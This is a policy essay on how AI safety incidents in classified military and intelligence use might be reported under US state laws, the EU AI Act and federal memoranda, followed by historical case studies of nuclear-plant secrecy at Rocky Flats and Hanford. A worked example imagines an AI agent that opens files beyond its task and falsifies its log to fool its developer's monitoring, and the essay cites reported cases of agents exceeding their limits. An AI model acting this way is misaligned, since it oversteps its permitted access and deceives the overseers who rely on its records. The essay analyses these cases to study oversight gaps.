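The missing contract clause has a limited effect because federal law overrides conflicting state law, with or without a clause to that effect. New York and Illinois therefore cannot force a developer to hand over classified information. The missing clause matters for unclassified details that only a contract protects. A developer could withhold those details in California, but in New York or Illinois it would have to break the contract, break the state law or persuade a court that federal law protects the contract.

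New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so a version built elsewhere solely for the Pentagon might be subject to California's law but not New York's. Morrison Foerster also notes that the RAISE Act lacks SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so a government agency that trained its own large model would not have to report to either state.

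Illinois has one safeguard that the others lack. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of their published safety documents. The developer may impose restrictions to protect national security, such as requiring the auditor to read the material on site and take no notes. But the audit covers only the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but would not directly audit whether it reported each one to the state. Illinois also cannot give the auditor a federal clearance.

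All three laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, once the state has designated one. This could suit classified incidents, because the report would go to federal officials who could hold the right clearances. But New York requires developers to send its own office a copy of every such report at the same time, with no exception for classified ones. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

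### Europe's broader exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. Any civilian uses of such a system remain covered. The reasons given in the act's preamble are that national security is the responsibility of member states under the EU's treaties, and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

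For systems within its scope, the act imposes much broader duties than the American state laws. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that this article has applied since 2 August 2026, although later amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. It adds that the act requires logs of what a system did to be kept for at least six months. The exclusion removes that duty too, so a European defence ministry could have fewer records to consult when someone suspects a fault.

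The exclusion may have a gap. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Article 2(3) excludes military systems without mentioning the models inside them. A lawyer could argue that a developer must report a fault in its model even if a military system exposed it. That argument seems unlikely to succeed if the relevant ministry objects, because the act also provides that it does not affect member states' powers over national security.

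### Federal rules for national security AI

The American government had more detailed rules for its own use of AI until June 2026. In October 2024 Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. It directed agency heads to monitor, assess and mitigate risks from their use of AI, including risks to physical safety, according to Alston & Bird's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

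On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, which presses agencies to adopt AI faster. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift away from putting cautious governance first. The new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, was mainly concerned with civil liberties, but the framework's minimum practices would also have been an obvious place for rules on incidents.

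Under NSPM-11, agencies are to make sure that the AI systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable, and that it is clear who is accountable for them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, says that commanders and agency heads remain responsible, and that no vendor may disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. If that summary is right, a developer that finds a fault in its model would have to tell the government before repairing the version on a classified network. But that rule does not require the government to tell the developer about faults that government users find.

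Older federal rules cover some AI failures regardless of the memorandum. The Pentagon has long required its components to report and investigate mishaps that injure people or damage property, and a malfunctioning AI system could cause one. The National Security Act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to tell the congressional intelligence committees about any "significant intelligence failure", which might include a badly wrong assessment that an AI model helped to write. Both rules concern serious consequences, so they would probably not apply to a bad summary that an analyst caught in time. Even when an agency reports an intelligence failure, the committees might not learn that a model caused it.

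It is not publicly clear whether any current Pentagon or intelligence policy requires users to report an AI near miss or notify the model's developer. The rules may still be changing. NSPM-11 set deadlines for several agencies to revise how they buy, deploy and secure AI. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements and the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon.

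A separate executive order from June 2026, Executive Order 14409, concerns the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service described its cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without requiring formal licensing or approval before release. Such oversight could help the government learn more about what a model can do, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to report what happened when an agency used the model.

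### A worked example: deception without injury

Suppose a military unit uses a commercial model as an agent to sort captured documents on a secret network. The developer's safety software is meant to stop the agent if it opens files unrelated to its task. The agent opens some anyway and falsifies its activity log to avoid detection. A week later, a technician discovers this by comparing the log with the network's own records. Nobody is hurt. Such an incident is plausible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and accessed outside systems without permission, including the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

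The developer may never learn of the incident. The technician works for the government or a contractor such as Palantir, and no state law requires either to tell the developer. The developer's reporting period starts only when it discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. OpenAI would have a fair chance of finding out if its deployment works as it has described. A company that only supplied a model for others to run would depend on someone telling it. Even if a cleared engineer at the developer found out, the engineer might not be allowed to tell the lawyers who decide what to report. None of the three laws addresses whether a company has "discovered" an incident that only one of its employees may lawfully discuss.

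If the developer learns of the incident, it must decide whether it meets the definition of a critical safety incident. Only deception could apply, since nobody was hurt and there was no great damage to property. The deception must be aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring, as it was here. Had the agent fooled monitoring software that belonged to Palantir or the Pentagon, the developer could argue that no critical safety incident took place, even though the behaviour would be just as worrying.

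The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the federal exclusion makes harder to establish. The developer could argue that sorting captured documents is a lawful federal activity and that any risk arising from it is excluded. A state attorney general could reply that the government did not choose to falsify the log, and that the same model might deceive its developer while working for a bank. I find the attorney general's reading more persuasive, especially in California, where section 5(b) of SB 53 directs courts to interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes.

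The state office would then struggle to receive the details lawfully, because its staff would need both clearances and a need-to-know. Some state security officials hold federal clearances, so Illinois's homeland security agency is better placed than New York's Department of Financial Services, which mostly regulates banks and insurers. The developer might be able to send an unclassified report, such as "a model deceived our monitoring software at a customer's site", if the federal agency agreed that it revealed no secrets. Such a report would alert the state to the behaviour but would not contain enough detail for it to judge the severity.

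The developer would also have commercial reasons to interpret its duty narrowly. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, while each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts is worth up to $200 million. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring. One report to a state office is unlikely to count as a pattern, but a cautious company might still limit its reports because it doesn't know how many would.

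The public would see at most a slightly higher number in an annual summary, and perhaps not even that if the office thought the entry would compromise national security. Classification makes surprisingly little difference to what the public learns, since it would also see only an anonymised summary if the agent had deceived its developer while deployed at a bank. The main difference is that the bank could freely tell the developer, and the developer could give the state a full account.

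### Why legislators left these systems out

California's and New York's legislative findings do not explain why the laws exclude lawful federal activity, and Illinois's act has no findings, but there are some likely reasons. States have little constitutional power to regulate federal operations, and a law that treated a military operation as a catastrophic risk would probably be challenged in court. Armed forces also kill people lawfully, so without the exclusion, a developer whose model helped plan a battle might have to report enemy casualties to California's emergency services office. Secrecy is another likely reason, because foreign spies would target a state database describing the weaknesses of military AI.

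These are good reasons to keep lawful operations out of the definition and secret details out of state offices, but much weaker reasons to let a malfunction go unreported outside the unit. The exclusions would be easier to defend if the same reports had to go to a federal body with the right clearances, but the state laws apply the exclusions whether or not such a body exists.

Incidents may be reported even where no law requires it. An agency may require reports in a classified directive, a contract may give the developer access to the logs, or a commander may want the model fixed and call the company. People can also ignore a legal duty that looks strict on paper. California's first annual summary will not show whether classified incidents are being reported, because the office may have to leave them out.

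### A federal alternative

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed a mandatory federal system that would avoid several of these problems. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using it for such an attack, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

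The developer would have 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could later investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega recognised that developers might make as few claims as possible so that they would have less to report, and suggested that the agency prevent this by reviewing each case before release.

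His definition handles the worked example better than the state laws do. A model that falsifies its log weakens any claim that its developer can monitor it, regardless of whether anyone was hurt or who owned the monitoring software. A federal agency could also employ cleared staff to read the full report.

But Ortega limited the proposal to threats to the government's security from publicly deployed AI, so it does not cover the government's own classified use. He noted that developers could in principle write similar cases for models they use internally. The duty to report falls on developers, who cannot report what a classified customer never tells them. Ortega suggested that consumers and companies building on a model might also need a way to report incidents. Extending the proposal to classified networks would require a similar route for military users, and probably a duty to use it. A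 developer that learned of the falsified log might still have to report it if the public version of the model had the same fault, but it could argue that a version adapted for the Pentagon is a different system.

An older proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), called instead for a voluntary national reporting hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards and does not punish companies. People could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and only government agencies would see sensitive details of AI systems. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as actual harm, so the falsified log would qualify. Companies would find voluntary reporting less threatening, but the hub could not by itself authorise a military user to send it anything classified.

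Ortega based his proposal partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires power plants to report many faults that harm nobody. He noted that in 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that a secondary containment structure had stopped working for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The commission regulates civilian reactors, but the plants that made America's nuclear weapons operated largely outside such independent regulation, under agencies responsible for both producing the weapons and keeping the plants safe.

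## Case report: Rocky Flats, Colorado

The Rocky Flats Plant stood 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver. From 1952 to 1989, its workers shaped plutonium into pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The federal government owned the site and hired companies to run it. According to *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data*, Dow Chemical held the contract until 1974 and Rockwell International held it from 1975 to 1989. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and later the Department of Energy, ordered the pits and also supervised the contractors' safety.

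Plutonium shavings can catch fire by themselves in air, and fine plutonium particles are dangerous to inhale. Plutonium also stays in soil for thousands of years, so scientists can compare what officials reported with what is in the ground. Much of the paperwork is also public. Between 1990 and 1999, Colorado's health department ran an Energy Department-funded study of what had escaped from Rocky Flats and who might have inhaled it. ChemRisk, the study's first contractor, searched both classified and open files, and its *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992) quotes many of the original documents at length.

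### The fire of September 1957

At about 10:10 p.m. on 11 September 1957, two watchmen found flames coming from a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which staff handled plutonium through built-in gloves. Scraps of plutonium had ignited. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which had no effect. They worried that water might help start a nuclear chain reaction, but they used it at 10:37, and the fire in the room was out within a minute.

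By then the fire had spread to the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust air. Dow had known for some time that these filters could burn, but no others on the market would trap the plutonium. Staff had also switched the fans to high speed, which probably fed the flames. At 10:39 gases exploded in the exhaust system, and the filters went on burning until about 2 a.m. Plutonium escaped through the stack, but the amount is uncertain. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* had to estimate it decades later from environmental samples and a model of how air carried the smoke.

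Dow's investigating committee documented all this in a report on 7 October, less than four weeks after the fire, and a supplement in December. The AEC evidently knew as well. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* page lists a file on the fire that includes a 27 November issue of the commission's "Serious Accidents" series. But officials reportedly told the public that tests had found no release of any consequence. According to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, nobody told the public or the state government that a major plutonium release had happened, and Washington had not yet publicly confirmed that the plant handled plutonium.

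### The leaking drums

Machinists at the plant used oil to lubricate their cutting tools and a solvent, carbon tetrachloride, to clean it off. The waste contained plutonium, and Dow had no good way to dispose of it. From 1958 or 1959 (the records disagree), Dow stored the waste in steel drums on open ground near the plant's eastern edge. The site was known as the 903 Area, and as the 903 Pad after Dow paved it. By January 1967 it held about 5,240 drums, roughly 3,570 of which contained plutonium. Some of the solvent turned into hydrochloric acid, which corroded through the steel.

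Staff noticed early on that the drums were corroding. *Development of the Rocky Flats Plant 903 Area Plutonium Source Term* (Weber, Rood and Meyer, 1999) traces reports of corrosion back to 1958, when Dow still kept the drums in a neighbouring area. In July 1959 workers began adding a rust inhibitor. A 1962 budget request stated that 50–60% of the drums in the field had corroded and were spilling onto the ground, and a photograph from that June shows weeds growing through the bottom of one drum. In 1964 staff put up a fence to stop rabbits from carrying plutonium away.

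Dow removed the last drums in June 1968, leaving bare, contaminated soil in a place known for violent winds. A memo that July called the plutonium inside the fence "extremely hazardous". Staff asked for approval to pave the area in October and again in November, and contractors finished the asphalt a year later. According to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Citizen Summary 903 Area* (1999), most of the contamination near the plant came from five windstorms between 5 December 1968 and 7 April 1969, after the first request to pave and before the asphalt was down. Workers also levelled the dry ground with a road grader in early spring, raising dust visible half a mile beyond the security fence.

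Dow estimated that 86 grams of plutonium had leaked into the soil. The state's researchers estimated that between 25 and 200 grams blew off the site, with a median of 52, so more than half of what leaked may have left. AEC staff knew of the contamination, but Weber and colleagues found no sign that the agency made a serious effort to deal with it.

The public seems to have learned of the drums only in 1970, after outsiders found plutonium outside the fence. Even then, official accounts differed on when the problem began.

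| Document | When drums leaked, or staff first knew |
|---|---|
| Dow's letter to the head of Colorado's health department, 1970 | Staff realised in 1964 |
| Dow committee's report, 1971 | First leak found in July 1959 |
| AEC report, 1973 | First sign of leaks in 1964 |
| Rockwell fact sheet, 1985 | Leaks between 1964 and 1967 |
| Weber and colleagues, 1999 | Leaks noted in July 1959 and widespread by 1962 |

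Dow's letter gave the state's chief health official a start date five years later than the one Dow's own committee reported the following year. This may have an innocent explanation, since several records describe 1964 as the year when the damage became large, and a manager could have treated that as the real beginning. But the letter also mentioned "a few" leaking drums, while the AEC later counted about 420.

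### The fire of May 1969 and the soil samples

On Sunday 11 May 1969, plutonium in a storage cabinet apparently ignited by itself, and the fire spread through several hundred connected glove boxes. Firefighters took about four hours to bring it under control, in smoke so thick that they could barely see. The damage came to $45 million. Some filters failed, but the roof held and almost all the plutonium stayed inside the building.

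General Edward Giller, the AEC's director of military applications, told Congress in 1970 that if the fire had been slightly bigger, it was "questionable whether it could have been contained", and that the cleanup might have involved hundreds of square miles. Yet the plant official in charge of nuclear emergency planning told the AEC's investigators that no plan for off-site damage was needed, because serious contamination outside the plant could not occur. Albright and O'Neill quote both men.

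Albright and O'Neill also argue that the plant ignored the lessons of 1957 in a climate of secrecy and pressure to produce. The two fire investigations support them on at least one lesson. In 1957, water worked where carbon dioxide had failed. Twelve years later, the building's procedures still allowed water only as a last resort, so the area that burned had no automatic sprinklers. The first crew tried carbon dioxide, which failed again, and their captain switched to water within ten minutes of the alarm. The fear of a chain reaction was a sensible reason for caution about using water, but secrecy did not keep the report on the first fire from the people who wrote the procedures, who worked for the company that had investigated it.

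Officials were much quicker to talk about the second fire. By the next day, a Dow spokesman had told reporters that there were traces of plutonium, but only immediately around the works (The Press, *Radioactivity After Fire*, 1969). The AEC issued a press release on 20 May and later published a summary of its investigation, which found no evidence that the fire had carried plutonium past the plant's boundary. Albright and O'Neill write that plant officials resisted telling the public about releases after this fire. This is fair for the plutonium that had already blown off the drum field, but too strong for the fire itself, which officials described more or less correctly.

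Edward Martell, a radiochemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in nearby Boulder, and his colleague Stewart Poet made their own measurements of plutonium in the soil around the plant. According to *Plutonium and Public Health* (Geesamen, 1972), they found contamination beyond the site that was orders of magnitude greater than the plant's measured releases would suggest. A local scientists' group published the findings early in 1970. The AEC's own Health and Safety Laboratory then took samples and confirmed that plutonium had spread in a plume reaching about eight miles to the east and southeast. The plume led back to the drums and did not match the wind on the day of the fire.

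Martell and Poet were looking for the effects of a well-known fire when they found a leak that few people outside the plant knew about. They needed no clearance because they could sample land outside the fence. The AEC's measurements and the state's later study both point to the drum field as the largest source of the contamination, but people still sometimes blame the 1957 fire. In Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *A September 11th Catastrophe You’ve Probably Never Heard About*, an interviewee says officials admitted that the contamination came primarily from that fire.

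### The raid, the grand jury and James Stone

On 6 June 1989 about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Pit production stopped that year and never resumed. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The plea did not cover the two fires or the drum field, which dated from Dow's time.

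A grand jury had heard evidence for about two and a half years, and some of its members wanted to charge individuals at both Rockwell and the Energy Department. Prosecutors charged only the company. The jurors then wrote their own report. The judge refused to publish it in full and released a redacted version in January 1993. Several jurors later asked the courts for permission to say what they knew. The ordinary rule of grand jury secrecy bound them, and it applies equally to cases unrelated to national security.

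In 1982, James Stone, an engineer at the plant, reviewed a plan to mix toxic sludge from the plant's ponds with cement to make solid blocks called pondcrete. Nakamura recounts in *Rockwell International Corporation v. United States* that Stone's report predicted the plan would fail. Rockwell went ahead, and some of the blocks later turned soft and leaked. Stone, whom Rockwell had laid off in March 1986, took his concerns about the plant to the FBI in 1987, and the government relied partly on what he said to get its search warrant.

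In July 1989 Stone sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Much of Rockwell's pay came as award fees that depended partly on its environmental and safety performance, and Stone argued that the company had earned them by hiding problems. A jury agreed about the pondcrete, and the court awarded about $4.2 million. In March 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Stone could not share in the award. Because news reports about the blocks had appeared before he sued, he had to show direct knowledge of the fraud. But the bad blocks were made after he left, and they failed because workers had used too little cement, not because of the pipe trouble he had expected. The government still kept its judgment against Rockwell, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Rockwell Int'l Corp* (2007).

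Stone could explain his complaint about sludge and cement without describing a weapon, so classification does not seem to have hindered him much. His report reached the managers who needed it, and they overrode him. Anyone at the plant who followed the case would have learned that an engineer can warn his employer, help start a federal investigation and still end up with nothing.

### How much harm reached the public

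The later contractor on the state study, Radiological Assessments Corporation (RAC), modelled 37 years of releases and estimated the cancer risk to people living nearby. It found that the risks were low, High Country News reported. The exposures that mattered most came from routine operations, the 1957 fire and dust from the drum field, according to RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*. Albright and O'Neill, severe critics of the plant's secrecy, accept that the harm to the public was small but note that doubts will remain about whether the researchers underestimated the releases.

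Johnson, in *Cancer Incidence in an Area Contaminated with Radionuclides Near a Nuclear Installation*, took the opposite view, reporting more cancer in contaminated census tracts than in uncontaminated ones. But his data cover 1969 to 1971, just after the windstorms that spread the most plutonium, and most cancers caused by radiation take many years to appear. The windstorms can therefore explain little of any difference he saw.

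The state's study left out the plant's workers, who suffered some of the worst known exposures. In October 1965 a worker was clearing a blocked drain when plutonium chips in it caught fire and burned for about a minute. According to one account, 25 employees had between 1 and 17 times the permissible amount of plutonium in their lungs, while the official investigation counted 15 with significant exposures. This fire attracted less public attention than the one in 1969, although the Energy Department estimated that it released more radioactivity.

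The low public risk does not excuse the concealment, because officials in 1957 could not have known what a study would find four decades later, and the neighbours had no chance to take precautions. But the finding does show that one cannot infer how much harm an agency has done from how much it hides.

### Which causes did most of the damage

Staff noticed all these events and recorded them. ChemRisk found thousands of small releases and accidents in the plant's files, but any major event likely to have affected people off the site had already been reported to an agency or the public. The three classified accident reports in the plant's technical library concerned small releases. If secrecy had mainly suppressed reports inside the plant, the files should have had larger gaps. They look more like what defenders of secrecy would predict, which is frank records that nobody outside the plant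 read.

The evidence for candour has limits. Researchers cannot find an accident in the files if nobody wrote it down, and the AEC's investigators in 1969 had no good estimate of how many plutonium fires staff had failed to report to the fire department. ChemRisk was also looking for large releases, so it could have overlooked many near misses. It could not publish some details about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because they were still classified.

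AEC rules made accident reports mandatory, but the official accident lists omitted the largest release. The lists covered only events, and a field of drums that had leaked for years was an "as-found condition". The same could easily happen with AI. If technicians discover from old logs that a model has been mistranslating one dialect for a year, they may never fill in a form that asks for the date and time of the event, because no single moment looks like an incident.

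The clearest harm from classification was that it kept information from people outside the plant, mostly in the early years. After the 1957 fire, Coloradans could hardly ask where the plutonium had gone if nobody had confirmed that the plant had any. The Energy Department declassified important information about the 1957 and 1969 fires only after Hazel O'Leary became secretary in 1993. Secrecy law does not fully account for the silence, however. The plant was just as secret in 1969, when Dow told reporters about plutonium within a day, and an official could have said in 1962 that drums were leaking without revealing how to make a pit. Officials chose not to, in keeping with an AEC policy of withholding embarrassing health information, which is more fully documented in the records of other plants.

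The drums stayed in the field mainly because of money, production demands and the lack of anyone who could overrule the plant. Managers turned down a request for a building to store them in. Weber and colleagues report that senior management saw work on waste as unproductive. Health staff struggled to convince their superiors that the problem was serious, because radioactivity in the air was still within the standards of the time. Engineering problems caused some of the delay. A centrifuge installed in 1957 to treat the oil worked poorly, a still that began test runs in 1960 corroded within months, and the system that followed needed nearly two years of modifications. But the AEC wanted pits as much as Dow did, and no independent inspector had the power to order either of them to clean up. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons plants until 1988.

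For years the Energy Department compounded the effects of secrecy by maintaining that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the federal hazardous waste law. A federal court rejected that position only in 1984. Until then, Colorado would have had little power to act even if it had known everything about the plant's waste. Grand jury secrecy came too late to affect any of the releases, but it prevented the public from learning why prosecutors had charged no individuals. That information might have changed how managers at other plants behaved.

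The benefit of earlier publicity is uncertain. After the soil findings, Colorado announced in January 1973 that land above a certain plutonium level was unfit for homes or businesses. Less than two months later, it raised the limit tenfold and dropped the ban, according to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a group critical of the plant. But outside monitoring of the air and soil became routine only after the 1969 fire drew attention to the plant. If it had begun in 1962, the drums might have been removed before the windstorms.

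It is not possible to tell from one plant how much of this to blank on secrecy. For most of its history, Rocky Flats combined classification with self-regulation, a production race and weak legal oversight, and there is no period in which one of them operated alone. Companies with no secrets to protect also left waste to leak in those decades. Thousands of drums of industrial waste piled up from the late 1960s at a Kentucky dump that became known as the Valley of the Drums. Rocky Flats may also be unrepresentative, because it is well documented as a result of an FBI raid, and a plant whose secrecy did no harm would be unlikely to attract a nine-year study. The case does show that full internal reports can exist for years without protecting anyone outside the plant or even prompting a repair. Judging whether that was typical of the weapons complex would require evidence from plants with other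 contractors and other hazards.

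## Case reports: Hanford and Savannah River

The AEC's policy of withholding embarrassing health information dates from the agency's first months. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer working for the AEC, wrote a memorandum asking the agency not to release any document that mentioned medical experiments on people and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wanted papers on such work classified Secret. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had appointed, released the memorandum, and Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted it. The committee published its own account the following year in the *ACHRE Report*.

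In some of the experiments, doctors from the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the first atomic bombs, injected hospital patients with plutonium. In December 1946 one of the project's senior medical officers recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. Two months later a declassification officer refused, warning of "a devastating lawsuit". In July 1947 Argonne National Laboratory told the AEC that its biology and health directors thought releasing the report would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused, according to the Advisory Committee.

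Haywood's memorandum is unusually direct evidence of motive, but it concerns experiments and shows officials keeping information from the public rather than from each other. A May 1947 note by H. A. Fidler, who had received the memorandum, links the new rule to accidents. For about a month, AEC declassification staff had applied the rule to records of routine health checks on plant workers and of accidental exposures to plutonium, treating them as secret. A colonel then told them that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

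The AEC's insurance and public relations staff also reviewed medical research before declassification, at least until April 1949. In 1948 the insurance branch warned that a report on blood changes in ten Los Alamos workers could have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees", but the AEC left the report unclassified.

A 1951 executive order restricted classification to matters of national security, much as the current order does. The Advisory Committee found that officials got around the limit informally, for example by telling researchers that information was unclassified but should be kept from the press. It also acknowledged that some officials may have sincerely equated bad publicity with a threat to national security, since the weapons programme needed public support. An official who classifies an AI incident report today could believe the same thing.

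### Iodine from Hanford

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors and then dissolving the fuel in acid, which released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays in eight days, so operators can avoid most of the release by letting the fuel cool for a few months first. Hanford's operators did not wait because they were rushing to build the bomb, and the site released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to the Advisory Committee. By comparison, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 released an estimated 15 to 24 curies.

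Hanford's managers then largely fixed the problem in secret. They let the fuel cool for longer and in 1948 began installing equipment to clean the exhaust. By 1949, daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. No outsider had demanded this, but an AEC panel had concluded that wartime levels of risk were no longer justified, and the chair of its working group on stack gases wanted releases as close to zero as possible. A classified organisation can therefore learn from its own reports, at least when headquarters wants the problem solved and the solution doesn't stop production.

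On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford operators deliberately reverted to earlier methods so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the exhaust scrubbers off. The Green Run, named after the "green", or uncooled, fuel, released about 8,000 curies of iodine. This was roughly 1% of what had escaped in the peak years, but almost certainly Hanford's largest release in a single day.

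The release was intentional, so it was not a safety incident in the sense used here, but much of the local contamination was unplanned. The weather was unfavourable, and the plume hung over the area for days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the permanent limit then used to protect livestock. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, reported that the risk to personnel was "negligible" but that his radiation safety staff would resist another such release. His report was frank, but neighbours who might have stayed indoors never saw it.

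Sources disagree about whether Hanford's managers understood the main danger, that children were drinking milk from cows that ate contaminated grass. The Advisory Committee concluded that nobody knew of this route in 1949. James Thomas, a longtime Hanford activist, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing* that managers knew of contaminated milk in the first year of operations. The committee had better access to the records and to a scientist who had worked on the Green Run, but Hanford staff had certainly been worried about farm animals. In 1946 a Hanford biologist named Karl Herde toured nearby farms posing as a Department of Agriculture specialist. Two security agents distracted the farmers while he held an instrument to the animals' thyroids. The disguise avoided alarm, but it limited Herde to taking readings when the owner was looking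 elsewhere.

The motives for secrecy were often mixed. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried about the public reaction and feared that an enemy could calculate Hanford's plutonium output from figures on the river's radioactivity. The fear about output was reasonable, and a classification officer today could cite it in good faith. But Hanford could have warned people about eating the fish without releasing any figures, and it gave no such warning for many years.

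### How 19,000 pages came out

The Energy Department released about 19,000 pages of Hanford records on 27 February 1986, after several years of pressure. It had restarted a plutonium separation plant called PUREX in 1983, which alarmed opponents of nuclear weapons. Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, recalls in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission* that a PUREX worker risked her own security clearance in 1984 by telephoning to warn of a possible explosion. The next year, farmers across the river showed Steele a map of cancers and early heart attacks among their neighbours. Newspapers and campaign groups then filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

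Hanford's top radiological safety officer had told Dorn Steele that the department had done no offsite studies and would not expect to find anything, but the released papers contained forty years of environmental monitoring reports. He may have meant that nobody had studied the neighbours' health, which was true, but his answer was misleading to farmers who remembered men with Geiger counters in their fields.

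Reporters and residents found the Green Run by reading the papers closely. Senator John Glenn then asked Congress's investigators to look for similar cases, and in 1993 they reported twelve more secret releases. Searches by the defence and energy departments raised the total to several hundred, according to the Advisory Committee. Apparently nobody in government had kept a full list or tried to make one until outsiders asked.

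### The dose and thyroid studies

In 1987 the Energy Department hired Battelle, a longtime Hanford contractor, to estimate how much radiation the site's neighbours had received. People objected to the conflict of interest, so an outside panel of scientists took over supervision in 1988, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later took charge. The researchers estimated how much iodine had left the stacks, then modelled how wind carried it to pastures and how much reached people through milk. The panel asked for Hanford's plutonium production figures, which were among the government's most closely guarded secrets, and the department agreed to release the figures for 1944 to 1960, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. to Lift Plutonium Secrecy*.

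The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study used these methods to test whether the iodine had made people ill. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle started with 5,199 births between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties, traced 94% of the group and examined 3,440 people. Each had an ultrasound scan, a blood test and independent examinations by two doctors. The researchers could estimate doses for all but 249, who had lived outside the area. If the iodine had caused disease, it should have been more common among people with higher doses. The counts below combine the figures for men and women in CDC's *A Guide To The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*. A milligray is a unit of absorbed radiation.

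| Thyroid dose (milligrays) | People examined | Thyroid cancers | Benign thyroid nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 368 | 2 | 27 (7.3%) |
| 10–49 | 634 | 5 | 50 (7.9%) |
| 50–99 | 623 | 1 | 41 (6.6%) |
| 100–199 | 626 | 2 | 49 (7.8%) |
| 200–399 | 591 | 2 | 45 (7.6%) |
| 400 or more | 349 | 2 | 23 (6.6%) |

Neither disease became more common as the dose rose, and neither did any other thyroid disease the researchers studied. They concluded in 2002 that any added risk was probably too small to detect.

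The best criticism of the 1999 draft came from a National Research Council panel that CDC had asked to check it. The panel's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* praised the choice of participants and the medical examinations but found that the researchers had overstated their certainty. The researchers estimated doses from models and from memories of how much milk a child drank half a century earlier, and for 38% of participants they had no parent or other relative to ask. Errors in such estimates can hide a real effect. The draft also reported only 20 cancers, when on the researchers' assumptions there should have been about 34, including 15 due to radiation. The panel judged that the study ruled out a large effect but not a small one. The final report added analyses that allowed for uncertain doses, with the same result, though some critics still think it understated the uncertainty.

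The study could settle little, partly because of secrecy. Hanford's scientists took few measurements of iodine in the 1940s, and Thomas writes that they avoided some sampling to keep from raising public concern. By the time researchers could ask people who had grown up nearby what they drank as children, many of the mothers who might have remembered had died. If an agency failed to keep the logs of a classified AI system, later investigators would have a similar problem, even if the agency eventually declassified everything it had.

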